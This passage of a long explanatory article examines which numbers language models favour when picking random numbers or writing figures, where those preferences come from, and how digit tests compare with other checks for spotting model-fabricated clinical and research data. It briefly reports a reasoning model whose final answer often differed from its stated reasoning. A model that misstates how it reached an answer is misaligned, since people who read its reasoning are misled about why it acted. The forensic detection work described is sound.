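Shaikh and colleagues also found that round numbers in a prompt can affect a model's choice. They told GPT-4o-mini that one of two stocks made a loss a certain percentage of the time, and asked it which stock to buy. As they raised the percentage from 0 to 100, the probability of choosing a given stock spiked at multiples of ten, when it should have changed smoothly.

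### Computing the probability of every random number

Testing a model by asking it for a random number has the advantage of an exactly known baseline, since every number in the range should be equally likely.

Most researchers have asked a model the same question about a hundred times and tallied the replies. With 100 possible numbers, a hundred replies are too few to estimate any one number's probability well. Ansari instead calculates each number's probability directly from its tokens, as the first section described. For example, if a model begins with "4" with probability 0.3, follows it with "2" with probability 0.5, and then stops with probability 0.9, that way of writing 42 has a probability of 0.135. Many models have one token for a number with a space in front and another for the same number without it, so Ansari adds the probabilities of both spellings. He then divides by the total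 probability of all numbers in the range, because a model can also reply with something else, such as a sentence.

To check the method, he asked one small Qwen model for a number from 1 to 30 and collected 5,000 ordinary replies. The calculated probability of 15, the model's most likely answer, was 57.9%, and 15 appeared in 58.7% of the usable replies.

The full study covers 18 families of open models, none with more than 8 billion parameters, and five ranges from 1–5 up to 1–100. In 15 families, Ansari compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version. He simply asked the tuned models for a random integer. Base models only continue text, so he gave them two solved examples, with the answers 4 and 9, before the new question. Some of the difference between the two kinds of model could come from the prompt format, although he made sure that both were about to write an answer when he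 measured the probabilities.

### Round numbers disappear after tuning

The results below for the range 1–100 are multiples of an even share, so 1.00 means no preference. Each is a median across 16 set-ups for base models and 33 for tuned models.

| Numbers | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, … 90 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| 5, 15, 25, … 95 | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| 1 and 100 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

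Base models choose round numbers about as often as other numbers, except at the ends of the range. Tuned models almost never choose multiples of ten and rarely choose other multiples of five.

The median share of 0.00 is weaker evidence of avoidance than it looks, because tuned models put most of their probability on a few numbers. If each model always gave a single favourite, chosen at random from 1 to 100, we would expect 91% of the favourites to fall outside the nine multiples of ten in the table. The median share for those nine would then be zero even though no model avoided them.

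The gap between round numbers ending in 5 and those ending in 0 is better evidence. The two groups are about the same size, and if models chose favourites without regard to roundness, they would favour 15 as often as 10 or 20. But tuned models gave the numbers ending in 5 a larger share in every range where Ansari could compare the two groups. In the range 1–30, the figures were 0.59 for 5, 15 and 25 and 0.06 for 10 and 20. It therefore seems likely that tuning makes models avoid round numbers, especially those ending in 0.

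In that shorter range, some models favour numbers ending in 5. Among the 15 tuned models in the paired comparison, three had 15 as their most likely answer, one had 25, and none had a number ending in 0. Chance would give about the same number of multiples of five. One small Gemma model gave 15 with a probability of 99.7%, so a batch of its answers would have a Whipple's index of about 500.

Tuned models also tend to favour odd numbers in the range 1–100. Avoiding multiples of ten, which are all even, automatically raises the share of odd numbers, so Ansari excluded multiples of five, the two endpoints and each model's favourite number. Among the remaining numbers, the median tuned model was 2.09 times as likely to choose a given odd number as a given even one, compared with 1.16 times for base models. In the ranges 1–20 and 1–30, about a third of tuned set-ups preferred even numbers.

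### Favourite numbers

The most common favourite changes with the range, and agreement between models falls as the range grows.

| Range | Commonest favourite of tuned models | Commonest favourite of base models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3 (30 of 33 set-ups) | 3 (13 of 16) |
| 1–10 | 7 (28 of 33) | 7 (11 of 16) |
| 1–20 | 14 (12 of 33) | 15 (5 of 16) |
| 1–30 | 17 (14 of 33) | 17 (6 of 16) |
| 1–100 | 42 (13 of 33) | 50 (4 of 16) |

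In the widest range, base models most often favoured the roundest number near the middle, while tuned models most often favoured 42. The tuned models' next most common favourites were 73 in six set-ups, 47 and 53 in two each, and 37 in one.

Tuning can push different models towards different numbers. In the range 1–30, it raised the probability of 17 in ten pairs and lowered it in five. In one Gemma model, the probability rose from 3% to 99.96%. In a small Qwen model, it fell from 18% to 0.04% because tuning moved nearly all of the probability to 15. An analyst therefore can't assume that one model's favourite numbers are also another's.

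The full output probabilities of larger commercial models aren't available, so the evidence comes from asking them the same question many times. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, made 75,600 requests to six models in seven languages and at six temperatures. Between 1 and 100, the models most often chose 37, 47 and 73. Some models gave the same number every time at the lowest temperature, and raising the temperature often made little difference. The language of the prompt sometimes affected the choice. When asked for a number from 1 to 5, Gemini 2.0 usually chose 3, but in Japanese it most often chose 1.

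All six of those models are now old, but the pattern had already carried over from one generation to the next. The informal early test *LLMs have favorites numbers* found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured 47, and Coronado-Blázquez reports matching favourites in its successor, GPT-4o-mini. The newsletter *Catch-up service* describes another informal test, in which the company Springboards asked large models to pick a number 100 times each. GPT answered 7 in 92 replies, Claude in 90 and Gemini in all 100.

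One of the six models, a small version of DeepSeek R1, wrote out its reasoning before answering. For the range 1–100, the reasoning sometimes listed as many as 40 candidates. In about a tenth of cases, it proposed a central number, usually 50 or 67, and immediately rejected it. It often mentioned 42 and 73 as well-known choices. The model's final answer often differed from the number its reasoning had settled on, so the reasoning is an unreliable guide to how the model chose, even where it looks like deliberate avoidance of an obvious answer.

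The anonymous web page *An Experiment in Machine Randomness* reports a more extreme result from a much smaller, informal test. Of forty random four-digit numbers from language models, every one contained a 7 and none contained a 0 or a 5. A truly random four-digit number has about a 46% chance of avoiding both 0 and 5, so forty in a row is far too unlikely to be luck. Still, it is hard to say from one informal test how general the pattern is.

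### Random numbers chosen by people

People show similar preferences when asked to pick a number. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, whose work Ansari summarises, asked 558 passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. Together with three earlier studies, this gave 1,770 answers, of which 28.4% were 7. Of 166 people asked for a number in the twenties, 27.7% said 27.

Kubovy and Psotka conjectured that people look for an answer that seems spontaneous, and so reject any number with an obvious reason to choose it. That rules out 0 and 1 (the end of the range), 5 (the traditional middle), 2, 4, 6 and 8 (even numbers), and 3 and 9 (multiples of 3), leaving only 7. Of 139 people asked for a number in the seventies, just 15.5% said 77, which the researchers thought looked too obvious.

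Tuned models fit this account in that they avoid the ends of the range and, between 1 and 100, favour odd numbers. But they don't avoid the middle much, and the account doesn't cover round numbers. Ansari therefore treats their avoidance of round numbers as a pattern not found in the human studies he cites.

There is some evidence that people avoid round numbers when asked to pick a number. Coronado-Blázquez describes a survey by the YouTube channel Veritasium in which about 200,000 people picked a number from 1 to 100. They tended to choose numbers containing a 7, such as 7, 37, 73 and 77, and chose multiples of ten least often. The respondents were internet volunteers, but the finding agrees with the older lottery experiment, in which people who invented random digits wrote few 0s and 5s. *What happens if you ask people to pick a number* (2018) reproduces a separate online poll of 6,750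 people, in which the top three choices were 69, 77 and 7.

People also favour round numbers in some situations and avoid them in others, as the models do. People who don't know their age say 40 or 45, but people who want to look random avoid such numbers. Their goal seems to matter more than whether they know the answer.

### Both habits on Whipple's scale

Whipple's index allows a direct comparison of the two tasks. The proportion of multiples of five varies across the ranges, so the table gives the observed share as a percentage of the share expected if the numbers in each range were spread evenly. A value of 100 again means no preference.

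| Task | Observed share on multiples of 5 | Even share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, 0–100 | 88.7–96.5% | 20.8% | 427–464 |
| Confidence, 0–73 | 71.2–82.6% | 20.3% | 351–407 |
| Confidence, 3–38 | 58.3–68.4% | 19.4% | 300–352 |
| Random number, 1–100, base models | about 19.3% | 19% | about 101 |
| Random number, 1–100, tuned models | about 1.6% | 19% | about 8 |

The last two rows combine separate medians from Ansari's results. For base models, nine multiples of ten at 0.92 times an even share and ten other multiples of five at 1.10 times an even share add up to 19.28%. An even spread would give 19%. For tuned models, the sum is 1.6%. Both sums exclude 100 because models avoid it as the end of the range.

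These two figures are approximate because the model with the median share of 10s may not be the one with the median share of 5s. Medians also do not reflect exceptions such as the Gemma model that always answers 15. The same calculation for the range 1–30 gives tuned models an index of about 38, even though four of the 15 models in the paired comparison favour a multiple of five. A user who pooled the most likely answer from each of those 15 models would get an index of 133.

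Even so, the difference between the tasks is far too large to come from these approximations. The same kind of model can score above 400 on one request and close to zero on another.

An analyst who looks only for too many round numbers will therefore miss figures from a model that avoids them. A two-sided test, which also flags a shortage, can find these figures with little data. Only 2.3% of batches of 17 genuine counts would contain no number ending in 0 or 5. Among 200 numbers that followed the pattern of the tuned models' random choices, about three would end in 0 or 5 instead of the expected 40.

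Round and irregular invented numbers can still cancel out in a mixed batch, so tallying all ten last digits remains safer. But irregular invented numbers don't necessarily end in 7. In 24 of Ansari's 33 tuned set-ups, the favourite was one of those already listed for the range 1–100. It ended in 2 in 13 of these set-ups, in 3 in eight and in 7 in only three.

A model can also use each digit about equally often without choosing digits at random. Harrison (2024), in *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance*, asked GPT-3.5 for 10,000 long sequences of random digits. Each digit made up between 9.9% and 10.3% of the total, so a last-digit test on a few hundred of them would not detect a problem. But the same digit came twice in a row only 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% in random sequences and 7.6% in those that people produced. When a model writes many numbers in one reply,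 it can take the earlier ones into account and vary its digits. It can't do this when each number comes from a separate conversation, which may be why models favour certain numbers so strongly when asked for one at a time.

### Irregular figures in ordinary prose

Models favour irregular numbers such as 47 and 73 when asked for a random number, where avoiding an obvious choice is part of the task. Inventing a statistic for an article, such as "a survey found that 73% of managers agree", is a different task, and models may have different preferences there. No published study seems to have measured them.

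The closest measurement comes from Clarethium's *Most AI Numbers Are Fabricated*, a March 2026 account by a single practitioner. The author had three models from Google and xAI write analyses of business topics several times with the same prompt. Between 77% and 100% of the numbers changed from one version to the next, and with two of the models, every number changed.

With the third model, about a quarter of the percentages appeared in all three versions, but most were common round numbers attached to different claims. For example, 70% described a company's revenue in one version, the rate at which projects stall in another and the allocation of staff in the third. The author estimates that 34% of them would have recurred if the model had drawn its percentages independently each time. A chance rate that high suggests that the model draws on a fairly small set of percentages. On this evidence,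 the figures a model reuses in prose are more likely to be round than irregular.

Nobody else has repeated the test. The word "fabricated" in the paper's title is too strong, since about 46% of the numbers that changed matched a real source. A model may have learned several true statistics on a topic and give different ones each time. The test also records whether numbers recur but does not tally their last digits, so the many figures that did not recur could include a surplus of 37s, 47s and 73s, spread across different claims. Finding out would require a large collection of such figures, with the ones copied from real sources removed.

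If models do write irregular figures in prose, other models may not be good at questioning them. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), models had to estimate a quantity from conflicting sources, one of which backed its figure with impossibly precise statistics. Claude Opus 4.5 noted that a confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% was unrealistic for customer data. It then called that source's 75% "the most methodologically rigorous despite the suspiciously tight confidence interval" and adopted it as its estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also called the interval impossibly narrow and answered 74%.

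## Where do a model's digit preferences come from?

A model may favour certain numbers because they are common in its training text. How it splits numbers into tokens and how it is later tuned could also affect its preferences. The cleanest test would be to train the same model on texts with different number frequencies and see whether its preferences change. None of the studies below did that, so the evidence is indirect.

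### Round numbers in training text

Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Oliveira, in *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*, used Google in December 2004 to count the web pages containing each whole number from 1 to 100,000. Numbers ending in 0 appeared on many more pages than others. With each tenfold increase in size, the number of pages fell to about a third for powers of ten, but to about a twentieth for numbers that don't end in 0. Page counts are only a rough guide to how often people round a quantity, because they include years, postcodes and product names. The number 2004 appeared on 3.03 billion of the 8.06 billion pages.

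Percentages show rounding more directly. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) searched the Pile, a public collection of training text, and found that the frequency of percentages peaks at every multiple of five, with spikes at 50%, 95% and 100%. They suggest that scientific phrases such as "95% confidence interval" contribute. In four of the six models that Dai and Wang tested, the most common confidence figure was also 95 or 100. But of 100 uses of "100%" that Zhou and colleagues sampled from online questions and answers, only three expressed certainty, and 44 were negated, as in "not 100% sure". A model could learn that "100%" is common without learning when it is appropriate.

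### How a common number becomes a default

A common number is a reasonable guess when there is little else to go on. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested this idea by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 count lists of 1 to 100 words or characters. Accuracy was more closely related to how often the correct answer appears in web text than to the length of the list. For GPT-4 counting characters, the rank correlations were 0.88 for frequency and 0.76 for length. Because smaller numbers are also more common, a second test kept the average length the same by comparing numbers at least twice as common as their neighbours with those neighbours. The models were much more accurate on the common numbers.

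That doesn't mean they counted better, because the guess a model makes most often will sometimes be right, as with the video counts. This fits the paper's explanation that the less certain a model is about what the input implies, the more it relies on what is probable in general. For example, when GPT-4 was asked to decode a message in a rarely used cipher, it once wrote the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

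Later studies looked for the mechanism. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that a less confident model's predictions are closer to the overall frequencies of tokens, and that some neurons directly adjust this closeness. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that a single direction in a model's final internal state encodes those frequencies. They describe each prediction approximately as

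P(token) ∝ (frequency in training text)^λ × (support from the context)

where λ measures how heavily the model leans on frequency. Suppose 50 is ten times as common as 47 in the training text, each is a single token, and the context favours 47 by five to one. With λ at 1, the model prefers 50 by two to one. With λ at 0.5 it prefers 47 by about 1.6 to one, and with λ at 0 by five to one.

In their experiments, λ was high at the start of a passage and fell as the model read more coherent text. It stayed high if they shuffled the tokens and jumped again if the passage switched to a different article, as a fallback for uncertain cases should. When they cut λ by 35% in Llama 3.2 3B, the model made 14.3% fewer errors on school maths problems, whereas random changes of the same size made the model perform worse. Larger models generally had a lower λ, as did 12 of 13 versions with extra training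 in reasoning or maths.

Liu and colleagues measured λ on ordinary text and only speculate that numerals have their own fallback distribution. If numerals do have one, a model that has failed to keep count of a long list, and can predict little more than that a number comes next, would tend to write a common number such as 50 or 100.

Word frequency can't be the whole explanation. In *RepProbe* (2026), a test in which models count repeated actions in videos, 10 made up 13.7% of answers and 12 made up 7.6%. The correlation between how often models gave each number from 1 to 20 and how often its word appears in text was 0.41, so word frequency accounts for only about 17% of the variation. When a model's answer was wrong, Ait Hou and colleagues could usually recover the right count from its activations, so a lack of information isn't always the problem either.

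### Small digits and Benford's law

How often each digit appears in training text may also affect a model's digit preferences. Shao and colleagues examined the 22.4 terabytes of training text for the open OLMo 2 models and found that its digits closely follow Benford's law. They then gave six open models their arithmetic test, in which the digits of the correct answers are evenly distributed. The test had seven tasks, each with more than 1,000 problems: addition or subtraction, multiplication, division, evaluating a function, finding a root to the nearest whole number, solving a linear equation and continuing a sequence.

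The models wrote too many small digits. In Mistral 7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%, while 8 and 9 were scarce. For each wrong answer, the researchers also recorded the first incorrect digit, such as the 1 in 5,132 when the correct answer is 5,832. These first wrong digits were even more skewed towards small values, and their distribution resembled Benford's law. This is better evidence of a fallback than the overall skew because it isolates the points where the models went wrong.

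Shao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a task that needed hardly any arithmetic: doubling the last number in a list. When the list ended 2.95, 1.81, 8.26, the model used 1.81 instead of 8.26. When another list ended in 1.05, it used the correct number. Across many such lists, it was more accurate when the last number began with 1 or 2 than with 8 or 9.

### Tracing the skew to neurons

To find where the skew arises, researchers estimated which digit the model would write if it stopped at each layer. They started from layers where 1, 3 and 6 were equally probable and tracked their probabilities through the later layers. The probability of 1 rose fastest, mostly in the last few layers.

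They also devised a *digit selectivity score*, which measures how strongly a set of internal values favours a digit. They convert the values into a preference for every token in the model's vocabulary, then rank the tokens from most to least preferred. The score for digit *i* is

score(*i*) = (sum of the ranks of all ten digits) ÷ (rank of digit *i*)

If all ten digits had about the same rank, each would score about 10. If the digit 1 ranked 5th and the other nine ranked about 50th, it would score 91 and the others about 9.

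The combined scores of individual neurons had a correlation of 0.949 with the digit frequencies in the training text. That is less impressive than it sounds, because with only ten digits, any two lists that fall from small digits to large ones will correlate strongly. Even a straight-line decline from 1 to 9 has a correlation of 0.86 with Benford's percentages.

### Does the skew cause wrong answers?

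Shao and colleagues next switched off, or *pruned*, the 0.01% of neurons that most strongly favoured the digit 1. They did this in four models on four of the tasks, and only while a model was writing a digit. The ranges below cover the four tasks.

| Model | Fall in the share of 1s (points) | Wrong answers corrected (% of all problems) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.8 to 5.3 | 0.18 to 1.36 | 0.00 to +0.49 |
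| Mistral 7B | 1.2 to 10.9 | 0.35 to 1.94 | −1.42 to +0.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.5 to 2.8 | 3.49 to 5.05 | −0.80 to +1.34 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1 to 2.2 | 1.16 to 2.14 | −0.40 to +0.53 |

The digit 1 became rarer in all 16 comparisons, and some answers improved. For the equation 366*k* + 9029 = 14885, one model originally gave 161 but gave the correct answer, 16, with the neurons off.

However, accuracy rose by an average of only 0.16 points, because pruning also made some right answers wrong. On the root problems, pruning corrected 4.96% of Qwen's answers, but accuracy fell by 0.80 points. Pruning must therefore have spoiled about 5.8% of all the answers, which is more than a quarter of those Qwen originally got right.

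The paper presents these results as causal evidence that digit bias contributes to numerical errors. The results do show that the neurons affect how often a model writes 1, but this is unsurprising because the researchers chose them for favouring that digit. The evidence about errors is weaker, because almost any small disturbance will turn some wrong answers right and some right ones wrong, and the main results include no comparison with switching off the same number of random neurons. Still, most of the corrected answers originally contained a wrong small digit, as 161 does, so the bias probably did cause some of those errors.

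Pruning a finished model can't show how the bias arose. Shao and colleagues say they do not claim that the training data caused it, because showing that would require controlled changes during training. The models they tested also had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Changing a 17 to a 15

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, changed a model's choice of number by editing a single neuron. Asked to pick a whole number from 1 to 30, Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 59.6% and 15 a probability of 40.4%. When they slightly raised the neuron's activation just before the answer, the probability of 17 fell to 49.2% and that of 15 rose to 50.7%, so 15 became the model's most likely answer.

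Qwen3-4B writes these numbers one digit at a time, and both begin with 1. Huang and Liu removed the edit before the model processed the 1, but the next digit still changed from 7 to 5, because the edit had already altered values that the model stores for earlier tokens and uses when it writes later ones. The last digit of a number can therefore depend partly on what happens before the model writes the first one.

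The prompt was unusual because 17 and 15 were almost equally probable. It was the only one of 18 prompts where an edit changed which number was most probable. In each of the others, one of the two numbers was at least 20 times as probable as the other.

The same neuron had a much larger effect when the range was 1 to 40. Switching it off raised the share of 17s in the model's replies from 2% to 77%, on prompts worded differently from those the researchers had used to find the neuron. They also tried 100 random neurons with similar weights, a comparison the pruning results lack, and none raised the probability of 17 by more than 0.3 percentage points.

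Even so, this is not specifically a neuron for 17, since the edit that helped 15 overtake 17 also made 17 more probable relative to 23. In two larger models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, no single neuron met the researchers' criteria. The researchers showed how to change a preference in a finished model, but they say its origin in training remains an open question.

### Does tokenization matter?

Tokenization affects which frequencies a model can learn directly. Llama 3 has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so it can learn that 50 is more common than 47 the same way it learns which words are common. Mistral 7B has one token per digit, so it must produce 50 as a 5 followed by a 0.

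Shao and colleagues found too many small digits in both kinds of model, which suggests that this difference is not the main cause of digit preferences. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, also found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent numbers in a similar way. They fitted formulas that read each digit from a model's activations as a position on a circle, where 9 is next to 0. The formulas recovered all the base-10 digits of a number 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral. No other base they tried exceeded 16%, except base 5. Llama therefore represents the separate digits of 375 even though it reads 375 as one token. Levy and Geva suggest this is because the training text so often requires models to use base-10 digits.

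This way of representing numbers may explain some errors that a last-digit test would miss. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100, so the last digit was still correct, as it was in Gemini 3.7 Flash's miscounts. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected only one digit, which was often not the last.

*RepProbe* includes a more direct check, which compares the words "one" to "twenty", each a single token. Comparing digit tokens would be unfair because a number from 10 to 19 may take two tokens, the first of which is a 1. With words, each model still concentrated on one answer, "fifteen" for Qwen3-VL and "eighteen" for Cosmos-Reason2. Token length doesn't explain this, and neither does word frequency alone, since "eighteen" is much less common in English than "ten".

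### What tuning adds

Tuning is the best candidate explanation for why models avoid round numbers when asked for a random number, since Ansari found this pattern in tuned models but not in base models.

Tuning also concentrates a model's choices. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) asked models to choose from short ranges in which every number should have been equally likely. Measured by entropy, or how widely probability is spread, the ranges offered about five numbers on average, but tuned models spread their probability as if choosing evenly between only two or three. In another task, a bag held 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7% instead of 50.2%.

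This narrowing could turn a base model's slight preference into a near-certain answer. But it doesn't explain why the favourite number often changes. For example, base models most often favour 50 and tuned ones 42. Perhaps the people who write or rate tuning examples prefer numbers that look random. Checking this would require the examples, which most developers don't publish.

Tuning also changes the effect of frequency. In the marble task, Lovering and colleagues compared how common the two numbers in the prompt are in Dolma, a collection of 3 trillion tokens. In all eight base models, a larger difference in frequency went with less accurate probabilities. After tuning, this relationship weakened or reversed in all eight. Two models that learn from the same text may therefore have different number preferences.

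### Why invented numbers may pass a Benford test

If models have absorbed Benford's pattern from their training text, the figures they invent may follow it too. A model could make up the revenues of 500 companies, and their first digits might still fit the pattern. Passing a first-digit test would therefore not show that the model had calculated the figures or copied them from a source. This is an inference, because Shao and colleagues studied wrong answers to arithmetic problems rather than invented data, but it agrees with Diekmann's finding that students' invented coefficients passed such a test.

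A general preference for small digits would be easier to recognise at the end of a number. In numbers with three or more digits, too many final 1s would be suspicious. But detecting a weak preference takes a lot of data. If 1s made up 12% of last digits instead of 10%, an analyst who had chosen in advance to test for 1s would need about 860 numbers for the average excess to be significant at the 5% level.

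The results also depend on how hard the questions are. If a model falls back on common numbers when it is uncertain, it should give more round answers when lists get too long to count. The same model could then pass a heaping test on short lists and fail it on long ones.

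## Do digit tests catch data and statistics that models invent?

In November 2023, a group led by the ophthalmologist Giuseppe Giannaccare showed that GPT-4 could invent the data for an entire clinical trial. Examiners found a digit preference in the data, as well as patients whose names didn't match their sex. In later work, digit tests have also detected some invented data, but other checks have usually detected more. Hardly anyone has examined the digits of the statistics that models put in reports.

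### The fake eye-surgery trial

The invented trial compared two kinds of corneal transplant for keratoconus, a disease that deforms the front of the eye. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024) reports that the researchers used GPT-4 with Advanced Data Analysis, a tool for statistical work, and asked for results that favoured one operation. The model produced data for 300 imaginary patients, 160 male and 140 female. In 2010, a real trial with 77 participants had found that the two operations gave similar results for up to two years.

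The journal *Nature* asked the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and his colleague Zewen Lu to examine the data. Besides the mismatched names, they found no correlation between patients' eye tests before and after surgery. They also found too many ages ending in 7 or 8.

Whipple's index misses this kind of digit preference, which doesn't favor round numbers. If 40% of the ages ended in 7 or 8 and the rest were spread evenly over the other eight digits, the index would be 75, and the data would rate as "highly accurate" on the UN's scale.

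Wjst, who later worked on the follow-up study, obtained the same data and listed seven flaws in a blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* No values were missing, which he considers impossible in real life. Some patient IDs made no sense, names and sexes didn't match, some operations took place at weekends, and a measure of visual acuity took only five values. The ages had an odd distribution, with many patients aged exactly 17. Last, a chi-square test showed that the second and third digits of two measurements were unevenly distributed.

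The cluster of 17-year-olds adds to the total for 7 even if the model did not generally overproduce that digit. A program could have created the cluster by, for example, setting a minimum age of 17 and raising every younger patient's age to it. That would not explain the extra 8s.

Wjst's digit test also has a doubtful baseline. He rejected Benford's law as unsuitable for these measurements and instead tested whether the digits occurred in equal proportions, but genuine measurements can fail that test. For example, a score with only five possible values can't have evenly distributed digits, even if the data are real. Wjst says that a real clinical data set would have been very helpful for comparison.

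Other checks have difficulties too. Wilkinson and Lu counted the missing correlation between eye tests as a sign of fabrication, whereas Wjst did not expect vision before and after surgery to be highly correlated. Deciding who is right requires knowledge of eye surgery. But a reader can see that a weekend full of elective operations is suspicious without statistics or much medical knowledge.

### Twelve data sets and 304 tests

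Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) ran a more systematic check in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*. In November 2024, they had GPT-4o produce 12 data sets for three fictional studies, each comparing two treatments for an eye disease. They ran 304 forensic tests on the data sets and found 103 signs of fabrication (33.9%). Only seven of the signs they describe were repetitive patterns in last digits.

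| Sign of fabrication | Number found |
|---|---|
| Names that did not match the patient's gender | 12 |
| First visits at weekends | 12 |
| Very weak correlations between study variables | 12 |
| Errors in calculating age | 9 |
| Repetitive patterns in last digits | 7 |
| Suspicious distribution shapes | 6 |
| Lack of uniformity | 4 |

There were 12 data sets, so the three counts of 12 probably mean that checks of names, visit dates and correlations each caught all of them. Last-digit checks caught at most seven. The table compares totals rather than success rates, and a data set usually has one column of names but several columns of measurements with digits to test. The success rate per digit test may therefore be even lower.

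The date check does well because the error it detects is large. If a model picks dates without regard to the day of the week, two in seven will fall on a weekend, and the chance that even 20 such dates all fall on weekdays is about 0.1%. One patient with the wrong name can also be enough to raise a question, whereas a last-digit test usually needs a couple of hundred values to detect a moderate preference.

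The age errors resemble the guessed ages in a census, but the birth date would normally be in the same row. An examiner can use it to recalculate each patient's age and identify the individual errors, which a tally of last digits cannot do.

Digit tests are still useful when easier evidence is missing. Researchers who share patient data often remove names and exact dates to protect privacy, so an examiner can check only the measurements and the relationships between them.

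Soon after the 2023 trial, Wilkinson was not very worried, saying in an interview reproduced by Medical Technology that every GPT-made data set he had looked at was "pretty poor". But refined versions of the 12 data sets later showed far fewer signs of fabrication (14 in 304 tests), and four passed as authentic.

### Numbers written directly and numbers drawn with code

A model can fill a table by writing each value itself, token by token, or by writing a short program that draws the values from a random-number generator. The difference matters for a digit test because any preference the model has for certain numbers affects every cell when it writes the values itself.

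If a model invents 300 ages by writing them directly, it may favour 47 or avoid 50, as models do when asked for a random number. If it writes a program instead, it may choose only the distribution, say a bell curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 12. A random number generator then supplies the individual ages. With a curve that wide, each last digit has very nearly a 10% chance, just as in an honest sample. The first digits won't follow Benford's law, but the first digits of real ages don't either.

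The drawn ages still count as uncomputed numbers here. A computer calculated them, but an age in a trial implies a patient, and nobody measured anything. The model chose the average of 40 for how it sounded, but the ages drawn around it won't usually have such a round average. In a group of 150 patients with ages drawn this way, the average will typically differ from 40 by about a year.

*Evaluating the Feasibility of ChatGPT in Healthcare* reports that two computer scientists agreed in 2023 that ChatGPT could supply code to create a data table with a chosen death rate. Code may also have generated some of the data in the 2023 eye trial. Wjst found "quite nice Gaussian shapes" for the quantitative variables other than age, as would be expected if a random number generator had produced the values. The same table has uneven ages and digits, but code does not guarantee even digits, because a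 program can also cut off, round or recode the values it draws.

Code can also leave traces in the correlations between columns. If a program draws each column separately, values that should be related, such as a patient's age and eyesight, will be almost uncorrelated. This might explain the weak correlations in Taloni and colleagues' data, although a model that writes values directly could also fail to reproduce these relationships.

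Values that a model wrote directly are easiest to detect when the distribution of the true digits is known exactly. A SHA-256 hash is a string of 64 characters that a program computes from a file. Each character is a digit from 0 to 9 or a letter from a to f. In practice, all sixteen symbols appear equally often, and two different files never share a hash. *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection* (2025) describes how GPT-4.1-mini wrote hundreds of imitation records, including hashes, to help train malware detectors. The prompt required unique values, but some hashes appeared more than once and some had unrealistic strings of zeros. About one genuine hash in 300,000 has six or more zeros in a row.

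These records had no underlying file, so every hash in them was invented, and the zeros alone are enough to raise suspicion. Invented blood pressures and ages are harder to detect because genuine values are already uneven and models are trained on many realistic examples.

### Synthetic data that nobody tests for digits

Many researchers openly ask models for artificial data, for instance because privacy rules restrict access to real patients' records. They want the artificial data to resemble real data, and digit preference is one way it could differ.

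The measures usually used to compare artificial tables with real ones would hardly detect digit heaping. *Generative adversarial networks vs large language models* (2025) uses nine, which cover averages, ranges, the shapes of distributions, categories, correlations and whether the rows are new, but not last digits. One of them compares cumulative distributions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Suppose real ages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years, and a model reproduces the curve but rounds every age to the nearest multiple of five. The cumulative distributions would never differ by more than about five percentage points, so the artificial ages would score about 0.95 out of 1 for similarity, even though their Whipple's index would be 500.

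Synthetic clinical data could also resemble real data overall but differ in its digits. In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for tables of surgical patients without giving it examples, then compared their statistical properties with those of VitalDB, a database of real operations. Even if those properties matched, the last digits might not, so someone would have to tally them separately.

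No published study seems to have applied Benford's law or a last-digit test to financial or survey data that a model wrote. For financial data, second and final digits look more promising than first digits, but the evidence for this comes from experiments with people and from models' arithmetic errors.

Survey data should be compared with a baseline that includes heaping, because real respondents often round their answers. The ages in India's 2019–21 household survey have a Whipple's index of 150.4. If a program drew 10,000 ages from a smooth curve to imitate that survey, their index would be about 100, give or take two. A test using the survey's baseline would flag those ages for having too few round numbers, but it might pass ages that a model wrote directly.

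### Invented tables in research papers

The largest test involving digits concerns tables of experimental results. For *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) had GPT-4o write papers about language technology, with results for experiments that never took place. They compared 976 of these papers with 1,012 recent papers by people. Three doctoral students who looked at 50 tables in isolation were only moderately good at telling which were invented.

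Huang and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on different features of the tables. One feature set, "DigitLaw+Precision", combines digit patterns with the number of decimal places. The results below come from 203 genuine and 195 invented papers not used to train the classifiers. The ranking column gives the chance that a randomly chosen invented paper gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing would give 50%.

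| What the classifier used | Correct ranking | Invented papers caught | Genuine papers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit patterns and decimal places | 95.0% | 70.3% | 5.4% |
| Table layout | 96.3% | 85.1% | 4.9% |
| Layout and density of numeric cells | 96.9% | 88.2% | 4.4% |
| Mismatch between numbers and headings | 63.7% | 14.4% | 4.4% |
| All features, with a stronger classifier | 98.7% | 93.3% | 5.4% |

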